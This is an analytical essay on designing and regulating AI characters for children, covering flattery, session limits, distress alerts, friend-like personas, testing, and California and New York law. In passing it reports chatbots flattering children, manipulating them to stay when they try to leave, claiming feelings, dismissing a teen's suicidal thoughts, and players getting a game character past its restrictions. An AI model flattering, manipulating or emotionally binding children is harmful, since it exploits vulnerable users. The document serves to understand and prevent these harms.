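Guidance on praise conflicts, even over nearly identical wording. The Department for Education gives "That's a brilliant idea - you should do it!" as an example of flattery that products must avoid. Kurian suggests that a storytelling character respond to a child's unexpected idea with "That's a great idea! Let's try it!", provided the idea is safe and suits the child's age.

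Whether an AI character should agree with a child depends on what the child proposes. If a 6-year-old wants the dragon in a story to open a bakery, agreeing keeps the story going. If she wants to leave a slow classmate out of a game, agreeing endorses something she may really do. A filter that searches for words of praise such as "brilliant" can't distinguish the two cases. The developer has to instruct the model to distinguish ideas inside the story from plans outside it, although children often mix the two. Kurian, for example, warns of a character that tells a child to pretend to fly and jump off a chair.

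A chatbot should also handle disagreement differently depending on the subject. The software that Ozturk and colleagues gave to children had an assertiveness slider that controlled how a chatbot responded when the user disagreed. At the lowest setting it gave way, and at the highest it kept its answer unless the user showed it a source that contradicted it. The firm setting suits multiplication but not a question about why a friend is upset, because the child, unlike the chatbot, was there. The same paper cites a study in which learners adopted fewer wrong answers when a chatbot said it was unsure. This is some of the better evidence for any setting, but it concerns facts, not advice about friends.

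In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), the American technology think tank ITIF advises policymakers not to "scapegoat sycophancy". There is little evidence that a flattering chatbot changes children's norms, but a developer needs less proof to change a prompt to reduce flattery than a legislature needs to pass a law. The developer can also undo the change if children get too little encouragement and stop trying. Praising something specific the child did, such as checking her answer, keeps most of the encouragement.

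The department also prohibits pressure to conform, such as "Your peers have already completed this task". The rule is important for AI classmates, because their developer decides when they finish their work.

### Session length and endings

The Department for Education expects products to suggest breaks and to have limits that pupils can't bypass, though a teacher can override a limit if they record a reason. These limits address compulsive use and safeguards that weaken in long conversations.

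A session limit can keep safeguards from weakening only if the next session starts a new conversation. If the software sends the whole earlier conversation back to the model, a child who returns after five minutes is still in the same long conversation. The department's standards address this more directly by requiring filters to work for as long as the conversation lasts.

ITIF also opposes regulating time limits. One good reason for caution is that a hard limit can cut off a child who has just begun to describe being bullied. A teacher can lift the limit in a classroom, but not for a girl alone in her bedroom at 11 p.m. When a child is in distress, the software should bring in a person before it closes the chat.

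OpenAI relies instead on a stated aim. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's written rules for its models, commits it to optimising replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does them no good. Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI follows that aim, but they can see whether a chatbot urges a child to stay after the child says goodbye.

Many companion apps change how they respond when a user tries to leave. The Department for Education prohibits products used by pupils from doing this. Removing the tactic takes almost nothing away from the child, so this is the easiest setting to decide. Kurian suggests adding a familiar ending for young children, such as a recap, a wave and a short jingle. A toy should also accept any ordinary way of ending the game, which Elias's toy did not.

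### Distress and the route to an adult

Using data on 10 countries, UNICEF (2026) estimated that more than 2 million children, or one in ten, turn to AI for advice on things that worry them. Some of these worries will be serious. *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots* (Firmino and Vosloo, 2025) mentions reports of companion bots that dismissed a teenager's suicidal thoughts.

The Department for Education lists signs of distress that products should detect, including mentions of self-harm, phrases such as "no one will help", sudden increases in use at night and repeated refusals to end a session. Depending on how serious the signs are, the product may direct the pupil to a support page or alert the school's safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection. The supplier has to confirm the safeguarding lead's contact details before the school can start using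 the product, so alerts should reach that person.

Alerts may discourage pupils from confiding, and false alarms take up staff time. In an invented example, 10 of a school's 1,000 pupils are in real danger, and the software flags nine of them and 5% of everyone else. The safeguarding lead then receives about 59 alerts, of which nine are real. A stricter threshold would save staff time but miss more children in danger.

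What the character says while the adult is on the way also matters. The department wants language that is "non-validating and non-pathologising" and always directs the pupil to human help. "Non-validating" could mean refusing to agree with a child that nobody cares about her, which is sensible, or refusing to acknowledge that she is sad, which would be unkind. The phrase needs a clarifying example, and the department is working with the University of Oxford on examples of what the standards mean in practice, according to the university's *Call for Submissions*.

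AI toys for small children can fail by responding coldly. CHIA's *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026) describes research at Cambridge on children under 5 who played with AI toys. The toys could support language development, but they did poorly in pretend play and reacted inappropriately to children's emotions. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* quotes one toy's reply, which ends "Let me know how you would like to proceed." The university warns that a child may get no comfort from either the toy or an adult. This could easily happen if the adult assumes the toy is keeping the child company.

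Making characters less friendly could also lead fewer children to mention a problem. The University of Cambridge's *AI chatbots have shown they have an empathy gap* cites research in which children disclosed more about their mental health to a friendly-looking robot than to an adult. The article describes Kurian's earlier framework for child-safe AI, a set of 28 questions for developers, schools and families. Some cover how well a chatbot understands children's speech, whether it has filters and monitoring, and whether it encourages a child to talk to a responsible adult about sensitive matters. The question about speech comes first in practice, because a toy that mishears a 4-year-old won't detect that she is upset.

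At home, an alert would naturally go to a parent, but some children are in danger from a parent. A character could let the child choose between two adults the family named when setting up the app, and also offer an outside helpline. In a game, the alert would go to a moderator, and any player should be able to call one with a button beside the character's messages. There is no evidence from children yet that either idea works.

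### Whether a character may act as a friend

The guidance differs most on friendship. The Department for Education tells developers to "avoid attempting to cultivate personal relationships with users". Kurian wants AI characters to be "helpful peers rather than authoritative instructors", with personas that "invite connection". Her concern is that a child who sees an AI as an all-knowing authority may follow its bad advice. This could have happened in 2021, when Amazon's Alexa told a 10-year-old to touch a live plug with a coin.

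The two approaches guard against different harms. A character that makes mistakes may be easier to doubt. The 8- to 10-year-olds who played the biology game with a partner-like AI did question it, but there were only four of them. A character that never becomes personal should be harder to grow attached to. Children using school software already have teachers and classmates around them, so there is little need for a friend-like persona. The department's rule makes sense there, but it would be much harder to apply to a storytelling toy.

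AI companies have no common position either. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* sets out four commitments for users under 18, including putting their safety first and encouraging offline relationships. The company developed them with the American Psychological Association, according to eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT also takes extra care with romantic role-play and with requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. These commitments still allow a warm manner. Character.AI and Meta went further and withdrew minors' access to conversations with AI characters.

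Roblox counts a game as having extended interactions if players can talk to a character continuously without a time limit, whether or not the character is called a friend. Its example is a game called "Your AI friend", but a game where players can talk to a dragon without a time limit would also qualify. That seems right, since a child can become attached to either character.

| Who sets the guidance | Whom it covers | Position on friend-like characters |
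|---|---|---|
| Department for Education | Pupils in England | Personas only in short, clearly framed role-play |
| Kurian | Ages 2–11 | A fallible sidekick, but not a humanlike friend |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT users under 18 | Encourages offline relationships, with extra care over romantic role-play |
| Character.AI | Users under 18 | No open-ended chat, but stories and videos with characters |
| Meta | Teenagers | No AI characters until a version with parental controls (January 2026) |
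| Roblox | Games on its platform | A separate category for open-ended conversation |

UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children* is more general. Its ten requirements include safety, privacy, transparency and support for children's development, and the third version, from 2025, adds material on AI companions. The requirements don't settle whether a toy may call itself a friend, because advocates of a sidekick could cite the one on development and advocates of a plain tutor could cite the one on safety. UNICEF followed up in June 2026 with *When AI becomes a friend*, which includes recommendations for businesses and urges regulators to prevent harm instead of reacting to it.

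The word "relational" causes confusion because sources use it differently. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Beyond the Engagement Trap* urges designers to move from "interactive" to "relational" AI instead of systems that keep a child tethered to a device. Kim and colleagues used "relational" for the chatbot that claimed to care. It is more useful to decide which particular behaviours a character should have than whether it should be "relational". A character can be playful and encouraging without claiming feelings, asking for secrets or objecting when the child leaves, and nobody in this debate recommends those three behaviours.

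### How developers test a character

Developers start by testing the character with a simulated child. They write a profile, for example a lonely 9-year-old who spells badly and has quarrelled with her best friend, and instruct a language model to write as that child. The simulated child and the character exchange perhaps 50 messages. A person or another model then grades the transcript by answering set questions, such as whether the character asked the child to stay after she said goodbye. Developers can run thousands of these conversations and have people check some of the model's grades.

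The length of the conversation matters even if safeguards don't weaken. If each reply has a chance *p* of breaking a rule, and the replies are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* replies is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance of failure per reply | After 1 reply | After 20 replies | After 100 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 63% |

A character that passes 99% of single-message tests will probably fail at least once in an evening's conversation. Failure is even more likely if the chance of failing on each message rises as the conversation grows.

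A simulated child reflects adults' ideas of children, because the model that produces it learned largely from adults' writing. It may be too articulate, and it won't mumble or wander off. The Department for Education expects developers of child-facing products to include children in their tests and to test each new version before release. Tests with real children are the best way to find out whether children understand a character and can end a session. Tests for dangerous replies have to use simulated children, because nobody should deliberately expose an 8-year-old to such replies.

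Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring method. *SproutBench* (2025), by Xing and colleagues, contains 1,283 prompts for three age groups (0–6, 7–12 and 13–18), written to draw out problems such as emotional dependence, privacy violations and the imitation of dangerous behaviour. The researchers tested 47 language models on these prompts and found substantial weaknesses. Models that scored higher on interactivity tended to score lower on age appropriateness.

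That result fits the trade-offs above, since the qualities that make a character lively may also make it less suitable for children. But it is a correlation across models, so it doesn't show that making one model less chatty would make it safer. The questions for the youngest group are also the least realistic, because toddlers don't write prompts. And testing with a set of prompts is better for finding bad answers than for detecting a bond that builds up over weeks.

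### What tests with one child miss

An AI character can treat children in a group unfairly even if each of its replies is acceptable. "Good idea, Maya!" is harmless if Maya is the only child. If the character says it to Maya six times and never to Ella, it is favouring Maya, but a grader who scores one message at a time will pass all six.

A sycophantic character can please a single child by taking her side, but in a group it can't always agree with everyone. When two children want to leave out a third, it may side with the two because they write more of the messages it reads. A test with one simulated child would show this tendency only as ordinary flattery, although in the group it would leave the third child outnumbered three to one instead of two to one.

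Other failures can occur only in a group, such as when the character reveals a child's secret to her friend, answers the loudest player first, or becomes the target of a dare. A better test would put four simulated children in one chat, give each a role, such as leader, follower, joker or quiet child, and have them quarrel. The developer would count how often the character answers, invites and agrees with each child, then swap the names and repeat the quarrel.

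Even this would test only how the character behaves. Four simulated children that run on one model may behave far too similarly, and they can't show whether real children would refuse to play with Ella the next day. To find out how a character affects a friendship, researchers have to watch real children, first with the character and then without it.

### Settings for three age bands

Most guidance treats everyone from birth to 17 alike, according to the Digital Wellness Lab's *AI in Early Childhood*, an account of a July 2025 workshop with 15 American experts. The settings below show one way to divide children by age.

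| Setting | Ages 3–6 | Ages 7–12 | Ages 13–17 | Basis for the age difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Plainly non-human, makes no claims of feeling | Belongs to a game or lesson, answers honestly about itself | Friendly tone, no romance | Some evidence |
| Memory | None between sessions | Progress in the game or lesson | Also facts the teenager can see and delete | Judgement |
| First message | An adult starts the session | Only after the child opens the app | The same, with notifications off | Judgement |
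| Agreement | Follows the story, refuses danger | Says when it is unsure, asks for reasons | Also questions one-sided accounts | Mostly judgement |
| Ending | Short session, same goodbye each time | Warning, then a fixed limit | Suggested breaks, and a person to turn to at the limit | Some evidence for the youngest |
| Distress | Alerts an adult nearby | Alerts an adult and tells the child | Offers a choice of adults, alerts one in serious danger | Judgement |

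The evidence on persona is indirect. Children under about 7 seem to make little use of what they are told about a machine's mind, so a developer can't count on an explanation to correct a character's claim to have feelings. Older children are less easily swayed by humanlike features but more likely to trust the information a machine gives, according to research that Ozturk and colleagues cite. Developers should therefore focus more on preventing pretended emotion in characters for 4-year-olds, and more on preventing false certainty in characters for 12-year-olds.

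Young children also benefit from repetition. Kurian cites a study in which children became more engaged and understood more when they rewatched an episode of the television programme *Blue's Clues*, which supports a fixed routine for starting and ending each session. Internet Matters' *How to decide if an AI tool is safe and helpful* adds that young children's limited working memory makes complicated menus hard to use, so a "get help" button should not be inside one. The minimum age for sharper disagreement and when a teenager should choose who receives an alert are guesses, and developers should treat them as such.

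Age is also only a rough guide to who needs protection. Radesky and colleagues expect neurodivergent young people, those who find social situations difficult and those with a deep interest in fantasy to be especially drawn to role-play with AI companions. A 15-year-old in one of these groups may need firmer limits than a sociable 11-year-old, but a company would have to collect sensitive information to know who belongs to them.

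If a 5-year-old and her 12-year-old brother play with a shared toy, its character should use the settings for the younger child, because she will hear everything it says to him. But he will probably find the character babyish and may leave the game, and he is a better playmate for her than the character is.

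## What the law requires of AI characters that act as peers

Most guidance on designing AI characters for children is voluntary, but New York and California will enforce parts of it from 2027. Neither state has rules specifically for AI peers. A dragon on a child's team or a simulated classmate is covered by laws written mainly for companion apps and general chatbots, and those laws sometimes suit AI peers poorly.

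### Notices, defaults and bans

Legislators have tried three approaches. Notice laws require companies to tell users something, usually that they are talking to an AI, but mostly don't regulate how the character behaves. Laws on defaults set the starting settings for children, such as no memory and a time limit. They let parents change these settings and may require outside auditors to check the company's work. Bans prohibit particular features, such as claims to have feelings, or whole products, such as talking toys.

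The approaches differ in who has to act. A notice relies on the child to act, and the experiments on disclosure give limited reason to expect that she will. Defaults protect a child whose parents do nothing, though a parent can switch them off. A ban requires no action from the child or the parent, but it removes uses that parents and teachers may want.

The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) would have kept companion chatbots from children if a chatbot could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexual interactions with them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, reproduced in the same source, he objected that it could amount to banning the technology for young people, and promised to help develop a different bill. That bill became SB 1119, which relies mainly on defaults and audits. New York instead banned some features.

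By July 2026, 12 states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

### California's definition and its exception for games

California's first law on the subject, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as a program that gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22601*). SB 1119 keeps this definition.

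The definition depends on what a program can do, not on how a company markets it. In *Adam's Law*, the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) therefore expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps. Including those chatbots seems right for children, since far more Australian children had used an assistant socially than had used a companion app.

A video game character falls outside the definition if it can reply only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation on anything else unrelated to the game. A character with only recorded lines meets these conditions. A character that runs on a language model can talk about almost anything unless its developer prevents it, and players will try to get around the restrictions, as they did with Darth Vader in Fortnite. The wording "cannot discuss" could mean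 that a developer loses the exception as soon as one player succeeds.

The definition also excludes voice-activated speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response. A plush toy that remembers a child's name would probably not qualify for this exclusion.

SB 243 mostly requires notices. Operators, the companies that make a chatbot available, must say that it is an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. They must also have a procedure for conversations about suicide. For users they know to be minors, they must say that the chatbot is an AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.

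### SB 1119: ages, defaults and audits

Newsom signed SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027 (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026).

SB 1119 repeals SB 243's three duties towards known minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but their replacements start six months later. The general notice and the suicide procedure continue throughout. Neither Californian statute appears to require break reminders during those six months, though a company could continue them voluntarily, and one that also operates in New York will face that state's rules.

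An operator must first either estimate or verify each user's age, which is called age assurance, or give everyone the protections meant for children. Few companies with many adult customers will choose the second option, because it would put adults under a child's time limits until the company knew they were adults.

Eichen and Leong explain that the age check begins when someone sets up a phone or computer and the operating system asks for the user's age. An app then requests a signal that places the user in one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. If no signal is available, for instance because the child uses a web browser, the operator must meet a stricter standard from California's 2024 social media law. The attorney general's proposed regulations under that law would accept facial analysis, government identification or cryptographic proof of age, but not a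 user's own statement of their age. The regulations are due to become final by the end of 2026.

The signal describes the account's owner, so if a 5-year-old plays on her mother's tablet, the character will treat her as an adult.

For users under 18, SB 1119 sets these defaults:

- The chatbot doesn't carry earlier conversations into later ones.
- It sends no push notifications.
- One continuous session lasts an hour at most.
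- All the company's companion chatbots together are available for two hours a day.

Only a parent with a linked account can change them. From age 16, a user can reopen a stored conversation, and the company can provide memory by default if it has effective controls to keep safeguards from weakening over time. The ban on memory exempts information needed to keep a child safe, so a company can track warning signs without giving the character itself a memory.

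The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from doing certain things with children, including expressing romantic interest, claiming a special understanding of the child, encouraging her to rely on it for emotional support, discouraging breaks, and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. Because the law requires only reasonable measures, one bad reply among millions is not automatically a violation.

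If the operator concludes that a child is in real and immediate danger of suicide or self-harm, GovBuddy's text requires it to alert a parent whose account is linked or connect the child directly to a crisis line. The operator should not alert the parent if doing so would put the child at risk of serious harm, an exception that covers children in danger from a parent. A child with no linked parent account may get only the crisis line.

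Before releasing a new chatbot, the operator must assess its risks to children and reduce them. The covered harms include physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, privacy intrusions and unlawful discrimination. Damage to a child's friendships is not on the list, and the harm has to come from "the child's use" of the chatbot. If a classmate's AI mocks a girl in a group chat, she may not count as using it.

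Independent auditors must check compliance by 1 January 2029 and every two years after that. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032. This exemption probably covers most makers of AI toys and many companion apps, but exempt operators must still carry out the risk assessment and provide the defaults.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf. Emotional harm qualifies only if it amounts to serious distress.

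### New York's banned features

Since 5 November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and regularly tell users that they are not talking to a human. On 28 October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a ban on 12 "unsafe" features for users under 18. The ban takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to both section 3 of the official text (the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B*, 2026) and ABC News' report on the signing (*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

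The law covers any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which includes nearly every chatbot. It exempts customer service bots, tools for efficiency, research or technical assistance that cannot respond on other topics, and systems for a business's own internal use. It does not exempt games or schools. The law does not cover robots that recite a fixed script, like those in most of the experiments with children, because they are not generative AI.

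| Behaviour towards a child | New York, from January 2027 | California, from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be human or to have feelings | Prohibits it, even for a fictional character | Requires reasonable measures against such claims by the chatbot |
| Claiming a relationship | Prohibits personal, professional and authority roles | Requires measures against romance and claims of a special bond |
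| Giving opinions | Prohibits opinions framed as its own | No rule |
| Praising | Prohibits flattery and sycophancy | Requires measures against praise out of proportion to the context |
| Remembering | Prohibits using personal matters after 12 hours or from an earlier session | Turns memory off by default, with exceptions |
| Encouraging secrecy | Prohibits it | Requires measures against advice to hide use or avoid telling an adult |

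New York's clause (a) prohibits output suggesting that the program is "a real or fictional individual or character" that is human, is alive or experiences human emotions. Clark and Fischer distinguish between a robot and the character it depicts. A company could have used that distinction to argue that only the character had claimed to be sad, but the word "fictional" rules out that argument. California's wording refers to claims about the chatbot itself, so the argument may still work there.

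Clause (b) covers output that states or implies a personal relationship, a professional relationship or a position of authority. "I'm your friend" clearly breaks it. "I'm on your team" is harder to classify, because a teammate may be only a role in the game's rules. A tutor that calls itself the child's teacher probably breaks it too, so a developer can't avoid the clause by replacing a peer with an adult.

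Clause (c) bars personal opinions and emotional appeals, whether or not the child asked for them. It would stop a companion from pleading with a child to stay, and it would also stop a character from saying "I don't think that's fair" when the child leaves out a slow classmate. The character could still point out that the classmate has had no turn, which is a fact about the game. But because it may not appear to have opinions, it can't disagree with the child as a peer would.

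Clause (d) bans flattery and sycophancy without defining either. Together with clause (c), it leaves the character little room to react to what a child proposes, because the character may not flatter her or object in its own name. It can probably still give specific praise.

Clause (e) rules out unprompted questions about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response. This would protect a child from an app that asks every evening whether she is lonely. But it also appears to forbid a character from asking what is wrong when a child suddenly goes quiet, as the angry girl in Peers4U did.

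Clause (f) restricts the use of information about a user's health, well-being and personal matters if it was learned more than 12 hours ago or in any previous session, even one that ended five minutes ago. This makes it stricter than the 12-hour limit people often describe. A game can still store the level a child reached, but it is unclear whether a tutor can keep a record of a child's mistakes in subtraction. Unlike California's rule, the clause has no exception for safety, so a system that connects warning signs from different days might violate it. This is a serious flaw, and the attorney general may not be able to fix it by regulation if the statute itself forbids the use.

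New York's clause (g) prohibits deceiving minors about the program's mechanical and non-sentient nature. Deception is judged by its effect on minors, including "credulous and unthinking minors", whereas California's general notice requirement depends on whether a reasonable person would be misled. New York's standard suits a 5-year-old better, because she may not understand a label that is clear to an adult. Clause (h) lets the attorney general extend the prohibition to other features that simulate companionship.

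The remaining clauses cover self-harm, drugs and disordered eating, secrecy and isolation, engagement that overrides safety measures, and sexual content. Clause (j), on secrecy and isolation, is the most relevant to friendship because it addresses encouraging a child to hide the conversations, withdraw from people or not seek help from suitable adults.

Before providing any of the 12 features, an operator must use an approved method to establish that the user is not a "covered minor", meaning someone the operator actually knows to be under 18. Without this requirement, the definition could encourage operators not to find out users' ages. In practice, the features are off for all users until they pass an age check.

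New York's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and other remedies, such as the destruction of unlawfully obtained data. The law does not specify whether each message, each child or each feature counts as a violation. If a character told 1,000 children once each that it loved them, and each child counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $25 million in New York. In California, it would be $5 million for negligent violations and $15 million for intentional ones.

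### The ban on chatbot toys

On 24 November 2026, Hochul also signed a ban on AI chatbot toys such as talking stuffed animals, dolls and robots (King, 2026, *New York bans AI chatbot toys*). The ban applies to making, distributing and selling them, so a family can keep a toy it already owns. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 9408--A* (2026), the ban takes effect on 22 February 2027, ninety days after becoming law, and expires five years later. Penalties run up to $15,000 a day for each violation, and the state doesn't have to prove that a toy hurt anyone.

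The bill's sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, said the pause would give experts time to study the effects on children. The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* describes a task force of several agencies that would do the research, but the text of S. 9408-A does not create one. Without research in the meantime, legislators in 2032 will know little more about talking toys than they do now. Research will also be harder in New York if nobody can sell the toys there.

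The toy ban covers only toys for children aged 12 or under that contain an "AI companion" as New York's 2025 law defines it. The law defines this as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. If a toy needs all three features to count, as the wording suggests, a manufacturer could remove the memory and keep selling the toy, though it would still have to comply with the 12 feature bans. A bear that can discuss anything for an hour but forgets it afterwards might therefore remain legal, even though removing the memory would not have prevented the worst results in the tests of Kumma.

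Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* reports that by June 2026 the California Senate had passed a similar ban, a federal version had been introduced, and a Maryland bill to regulate AI toys had died.

### A dragon that missed the child

A 9-year-old might play an online game with an AI dragon that says, "I missed you!" when she logs in after a weekend away.

Whether California's two laws apply depends on what the dragon can talk about besides the game. If it can discuss only the game, it is not a companion chatbot, and neither law applies. This exception depends only on subject matter, so the dragon could still tell the child every day that it missed her. If it can also chat about school and her grandmother, it probably meets the definition. From July 2027, the developer would need to take reasonable measures to stop it from claiming emotion, and to include the defaults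 on memory and time. It would be a weak defence to argue that the dragon is a character and the chatbot itself claimed nothing, because "I missed you" is addressed to the real child about her real absence.

The line will almost certainly be illegal in New York from January 2027, even if the dragon can talk about only a few topics, because it attributes a human emotion to a fictional character and implies a relationship with the child. Even "I'm hungry, let's find some sheep" may be a problem, because it suggests that the dragon is alive. Read strictly, the law would require every animal character that uses generative AI in a children's game to present itself as a machine.

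The developer could have the game say, "Welcome back. The nest is where you left it." That line is legal in both states, and the game loses little by using it. Removing the hungry dragon is a greater loss, because a child can pretend that the dragon is hungry without believing that she hurt anyone by going to bed.

### A classmate for practising quarrels

The second character is a simulated classmate who, like Sagi in Lilo, refuses to invite a friend to his party. A 10-year-old argues with him for 20 minutes to practise resolving conflict.

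California law may not cover the practice chat, which keeps no memory after the session and so arguably can't sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. The definition would fit better if a school used the same AI classmate every week and the character remembered earlier quarrels. SB 1119 exempts colleges that offer chatbots for education, but not primary schools. In that case, the operator would face the ban on claiming emotions, but could point out that it had clearly framed the exercise as role-play.

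The practice chat conflicts with three clauses of New York's law. Reut acts hurt, which breaks clause (a). Sagi's insistence on a boys-only party is an opinion, so it falls under clause (c). Clause (b) applies because the child imagines that both characters are her friends, and the mentor could count as an authority figure. Telling her that they are all AI does not remove the conflict, because the law has no exception for disclosure. The exemption for research assistance seems meant for tools that look things up, and is unlikely to cover a study in which children talk to characters.

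A developer could stay outside the law by having people write all the lines in advance, but the program could not then respond to what a child says. The developer could also have the AI narrate a story about two children who quarrel, but the child would then be discussing the quarrel instead of taking part in it. The Department for Education in England handles this better by allowing characters in short, clearly framed role-play for a lesson. Lilo's benefits are not well established, but a drawback of New York's law is that it prevents anyone from testing them on children there.

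### An assistant in a mixed-age group chat

In the third case, two 12-year-olds, Maya and Ella, share a group chat with Ella's 16-year-old brother and a 19-year-old cousin. A general assistant answers whenever someone tags it.

The assistant is probably a companion chatbot in California and certainly a covered system in New York. But both laws describe a conversation between a program and "a user" whose age the operator knows. Neither specifies which rules apply when the cousin asks a question and the 12-year-olds read the reply. The safest course for a company is to apply the rules for the youngest member to every message in the chat. A company that applied them only when a child tagged the assistant could argue that it had followed the text of the laws.

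Time limits are also hard to apply. If the assistant sends six short replies over an afternoon, it is unclear whether Maya has used it for six minutes, for four hours or not at all.

The biggest gap concerns what one child reveals about another. New York's memory clause covers personal information that the program acquired "from the user". If Ella tells the assistant that Maya's parents are divorcing, and it mentions this to the group a week later, the information did not come from Maya. Clause (f) may therefore protect Ella's secrets from her chatbot without protecting Maya's. California's default protects Maya better because it turns off the reuse of earlier conversations for child users, whatever the subject. But if the cousin told the assistant about the divorce, an adult's settings might apply.

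Neither law requires the other members of a chat to consent before someone adds an AI, or gives a child the right to have it removed. Legislators seem to have been thinking of a private conversation between one child and one chatbot.

### The rules elsewhere

The European Union relies mainly on notice. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act has required providers to make sure that people know they are interacting with an AI, at the latest when the interaction begins, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. This would help a child who can't tell that another player is software. A talking bear may need no notice, because a reasonable person wouldn't mistake it for a human, and providers don't have to say under this rule that the bear has no feelings. Since February 2025, the Act has also prohibited AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age,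 but only if it materially distorts their behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

Australia regulates content through industry codes on age-restricted material, which have applied to AI companions since 9 March 2026. The codes aim to keep sexual material and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating away from children, if necessary through age checks. They would have been relevant to Kumma's replies about sex, but they don't restrict a dragon from saying it missed a child.

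China's rules on human-like AI services are closer to New York's. The internet regulator and other agencies issued them in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They prohibit companies from offering minors virtual relatives or romantic partners, and require a guardian's consent before a child under 14 uses other human-like companions. Because the ban covers only the most intimate roles, a virtual classmate could still be legal with a guardian's consent. China draws a more precise line than New York, although a child can also grow attached to a virtual classmate.

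The United States has no federal law of this kind. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill from October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks. The CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, relies on defaults instead and would let parents set time limits, adjust privacy and turn off notifications. Neither has become law, and LaCasse describes the states as acting in place of Congress. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, and a federal statute could still override their rules.

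### Whether New York's ban is too broad

The Business Council, New York's main business lobby, opposed the feature ban in May 2026. Its *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that the definition covers every generative AI tool with a text or voice interface, including reading and language-learning apps, which do not pose the dangers of a companion. The council also wanted the state to see how its 2025 notice law worked before passing another.

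Legislators changed the bill to address two of the lobby's complaints. They removed a ban on the words "I", "my" and "me", and a provision that let individuals sue for punitive damages. But they kept the broad definition and the vague terms. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told LaCasse that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

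Supporters have mostly replied by pointing to the stakes. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the sponsors, cited Adam Raine's death. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group, argued that lawmakers, the attorney general and advocates had written the bill, not the industry it regulates. These are good reasons to pass a law, but they don't answer the complaint that this one is unclear. A better argument for the broad definition is that Adam and Mathias Habib both began by using a general assistant for schoolwork, so a law limited to products designed as companions might not have covered their use.

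### Tutors and homework

The Business Council warned that an AI tutor could break the law by saying "I think you did a great job on that answer", and that poorer children would lose a substitute for private tutoring. The final law has no exemption for education, so this objection still applies, unlike the Council's complaint about pronouns.

An ordinary tutor need not lose much. It can still say "You checked the last step and found the mistake," which is neither an opinion nor flattery and probably teaches more than either. A developer can also make a tutor refer to itself as a program. Companies' reaction to uncertainty is a stronger concern. With $25,000 at stake per violation and no period to correct an honest mistake, some may find it cheaper to exclude everyone under 18, as Character.AI did with open-ended chat. SB 1119 creates a similar incentive because operators that keep children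 out avoid most of its duties. Either law could therefore produce the general ban that Newsom vetoed.

Simulated classmates and other characters that depend on having feelings and views could lose much more than tutors could. The Business Council did not mention such characters.

### Age checks and privacy

Age checks affect adults too, because a company can't identify the children without checking everyone. The Business Council fears that companies will collect sensitive data about all their users. ITIF also opposes universal checks, and proposes letting parents set a "child flag" once on each device and requiring apps to check for it. The flag would indicate only that the user is underage, so a chatbot company would need no other personal information.

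Both states have tried to make age checks less intrusive. New York requires operators to delete age data immediately after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it. They must also offer at least one method that avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous. A user's own statement about her age counts only if she says she is a minor. California's age signal resembles ITIF's flag but doesn't require a parent to opt in. This matters because parents who aren't worried may never set a flag. However, people using a web browser may still have to provide a face scan or an identity document under California's system.

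An accurate age check would also solve only part of the problem. New York applies the same 12 prohibitions to a 5-year-old and a 17-year-old, although a 17-year-old is much less likely to think a dragon character is really hurt. California sets different rules by age for memory and for a parent's power to block access, but not for what the character may claim about itself.

### Free speech

The Business Council raised constitutional concerns about age checks in particular. The Supreme Court made those concerns harder to sustain in 2025, when it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. But that case concerned material that states may keep from minors, and a chatbot's opinion of a book is not that kind of material. In 2011 the court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors because video games are protected speech.

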